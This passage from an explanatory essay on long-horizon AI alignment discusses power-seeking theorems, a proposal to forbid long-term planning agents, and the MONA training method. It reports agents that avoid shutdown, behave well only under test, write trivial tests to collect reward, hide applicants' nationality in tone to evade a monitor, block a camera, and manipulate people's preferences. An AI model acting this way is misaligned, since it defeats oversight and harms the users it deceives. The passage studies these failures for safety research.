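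| γ | Avoids shutdown, lobby next door | Avoids shutdown, lobby after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 64% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 86% |

The discounting that makes an agent with γ = 0.95 drain the aquifer also makes it nearly indifferent to power that takes a hundred steps to acquire. Raising γ to protect the aquifer makes distant power attractive again. But a low γ does little to stop the agent from seeking power within easy reach. An agent with an effective horizon of only two steps still avoids shutdown 70% of the time when the lobby is next door.

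Turner and colleagues' theorems take any assignment of rewards to states, without assuming the rewards are random, and consider every way of reshuffling it. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, then at every value of the discount factor γ, at least as many reshufflings favour the first action as favour the second. This condition is hard to satisfy in realistic environments. A second theorem applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such agents tend to end up where a larger number of permanent outcomes are available, and so tend to avoid shutdown.

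The theorems concern agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe. They also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a reason. An agent with a high enough reward for being off would accept shutdown. Turner later extended the results to many decision procedures that aren't optimal, provided that changing their settings can redirect them to different outcomes. This makes power-seeking harder to dismiss as peculiar to optimal agents, but it doesn't show that any particular trained system seeks power.

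An agent that keeps its options open can also benefit people. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will tend not to smash a vase without reason, because smashing it removes possibilities. A far-sighted agent might preserve the aquifer for the same reason, but it would be preserving its own options, and it might equally well lock the town out of the pumps to do so.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell consider agents that plan over long periods much more effectively than people can. If such an agent maximises a reward that people control, it has a reason to secure the reward by preventing them from interfering. Safety tests may not reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Testing is also dangerous if the agent believes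 it could escape human control during the test. The paper therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and control the resources needed to build them.

The argument is conceptual and depends on whether training produces an agent that really pursues reward over the long term. But it applies directly to one way of correcting alignment myopia, which is to measure users' well-being for ten years and train an assistant by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total. This would reward the assistant for making decade-long plans in an environment that includes the users, the developer and whoever measures well-being.

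### Short-sighted planning with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get useful behaviour over long periods without this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits action a in state s only with

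r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long project, since each step that looks useful earns approval, but it gains nothing from a step whose purpose only the agent understands.

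MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a bad action sound good.

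MONA was tested in three settings, with the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning in each. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Both models tried this strategy of writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

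The second setting was a loan application. A model had to rewrite the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the form listed her as Welsh, the model's summary presented her low ratio of debt to income as a strength. When the form listed her as English, the summary presented her very low disposable income as a concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form hardly affected its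 decisions.

The third setting was a simulated grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box enter the hole, so the agent was supposed to score once. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, while fully myopic agents didn't. When the overseer's judgements were less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even when the judgements were very noisy, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

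*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released data for this task. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes, while those trained with MONA never did, and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so it had mostly failed to learn anything. Its lack of cheating therefore isn't good evidence that an imperfect overseer is safe.

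Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. MONA can also keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. A system trained this way might also never learn a method of refilling aquifers that hydrologists couldn't follow.

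### Where the foresight comes from

An ordinary chatbot trained with RLHF resembles a MONA agent because its episode ends after one response. Denton and colleagues object to short-sighted scoring, whereas Cohen, Kolt and their co-authors object to machines that plan far ahead. A developer could satisfy both by keeping the system's own horizon short and having its evaluator look further ahead.

Suppose the town's planning agent is trained in this way, and its overseer discounts the losses from draining the aquifer at γ = 0.99. Draining earns 10 units immediately and an approval of −36.6, so the agent learns to preserve the water without planning for year 100 itself. If the overseer discounts at γ = 0.95, the approval is only −0.12, and the agent drains the aquifer. An overseer who wrongly believes that the aquifer refills subtracts nothing. Because MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead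 of the agent's, the overseer's mistaken beliefs and discount rate carry over into what the agent learns to do.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA also can't prevent sycophancy, because a single pleasing answer is enough to earn the reward. For the same reason, it can't prevent a single answer that persuades a council to drain its aquifer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in it. But small steps, like confirmation gates, can still allow harm to accumulate.

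Researchers disagree about whether the evaluator should see outcomes. Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback made assistants more honest by showing the evaluator what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the same method can bring back multi-step hacking. In another version of the loan experiment, they based approval on what a second, frozen model decided after reading the rewritten application. The first model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which earned approval through the frozen model's decisions. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on what the agent achieves, and the two are the same if the overseer simply waits for the final result and rewards that.

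A developer could still use outcomes to educate the overseer. A hydrologist or a forecasting model can learn what to expect from records of towns that drained their aquifers decades ago, which the agent had no influence on. Raters could learn from follow-up ratings like those from BITE which kinds of answer people tend to regret. The risk returns if the developer keeps retraining the overseer on the results of the agent's own advice, because later versions of the agent are then rewarded for whatever produced good-looking results. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that an overseer could commission research or consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. These methods may predict long-term effects better than one rater can, but they can also go wrong. For example, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score for the loan model, and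 so reward the trick.

Written principles can supply some of the foresight as well, and so can side-effect penalties for actions that a program can recognise as irreversible.

### Paternalism

Giving later judgements more weight can mean overruling what someone wants now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would break the promise that made the assistant useful.

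One reply is that a later judgement is still the person's own. A shopper who discovers that the television lacks 8K is judging the purchase by their own preferences, not by someone else's idea of a good life. Much of the harm from immediate approval comes from false or flattering answers, and a developer can correct those without letting the assistant refuse requests.

This reply doesn't help Alice, who has all the facts and has changed her mind. Asking her a year later might not settle it either, since she could be glad of the meal or regret it depending on her health at the time. A reasonable compromise is to let her decide in advance how binding her instruction should be, perhaps with a day's delay before she can cancel it. Denton and colleagues reject a single fixed standard of long-term welfare because standards vary between people and cultures. They ask developers to state whose welfare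 they are promoting, over what period and according to which values.

The paternalism objection is much weaker when other people bear the harm. It applies to refusing to sell Alice a burger for her own good, but not to refusing to help a town take water from the residents of year 100, because that refusal protects someone else. A developer who worries about paternalism can therefore let people make their own mistakes and still give full weight to harms to others.

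### Changing what people will approve of

If an assistant's reward depends on what people think later, it can earn the reward by serving them well or by changing what they think. Carroll and colleagues study this with decision problems in which the AI system can influence how the human's reward function changes. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three.

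They prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the person's long-run average rating after the switch can be higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the switch. For example, suppose changing someone lowers their approval by 100 units once and then raises it by 1 unit per step. The gains offset the loss after 100 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the later gains at 99 units, just under the 100-unit loss, so it would not make the change. At γ = 0.995 the gains are worth 199 units, so the agent makes the change.

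A short horizon isn't always safer, though. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement today and reduces their trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that lengthening the horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to produce gains, but can also reveal the downsides of influence.

Using only the final judgement makes the problem worse, because it ignores Bob's early objections and makes manipulating him optimal even with a horizon of one step. Similarly, an assistant that drained the aquifer could earn approval in year 100 by persuading the residents that they prefer a dry town.

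Judging everything by the person's original preferences, the obvious remedy, can lock in values that the person would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot will keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought if its user endorsed them at the start. This remedy also doesn't fully remove the system's influence on the person. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one won't make him happy. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps pushing after he comes to dislike it.

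Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own proposal includes a test that they call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

Here θ is one of the person's possible states of mind, π is the system's policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and EU is expected utility. Converting Bob fails the test because the original Bob objects. Teaching someone to read would probably pass. Draining the town's aquifer fails if residents whom nobody had persuaded would object, however many others the assistant could win over.

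The drawback is that almost anything controversial also fails the test. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. A town choosing between two imperfect water plans might get no help if each plan was worse than inaction from someone's point of view. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should prevail.

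MONA avoids part of this problem because its agent gains nothing from making people easier to please next year. The agent can still gain from misleading the overseer about the action they are evaluating. The overseer's own values may also change over years of working with the system, even if no single action is chosen to change them. A developer could limit this by having some overseers who don't use the assistant and comparing their judgements with those of people who do.
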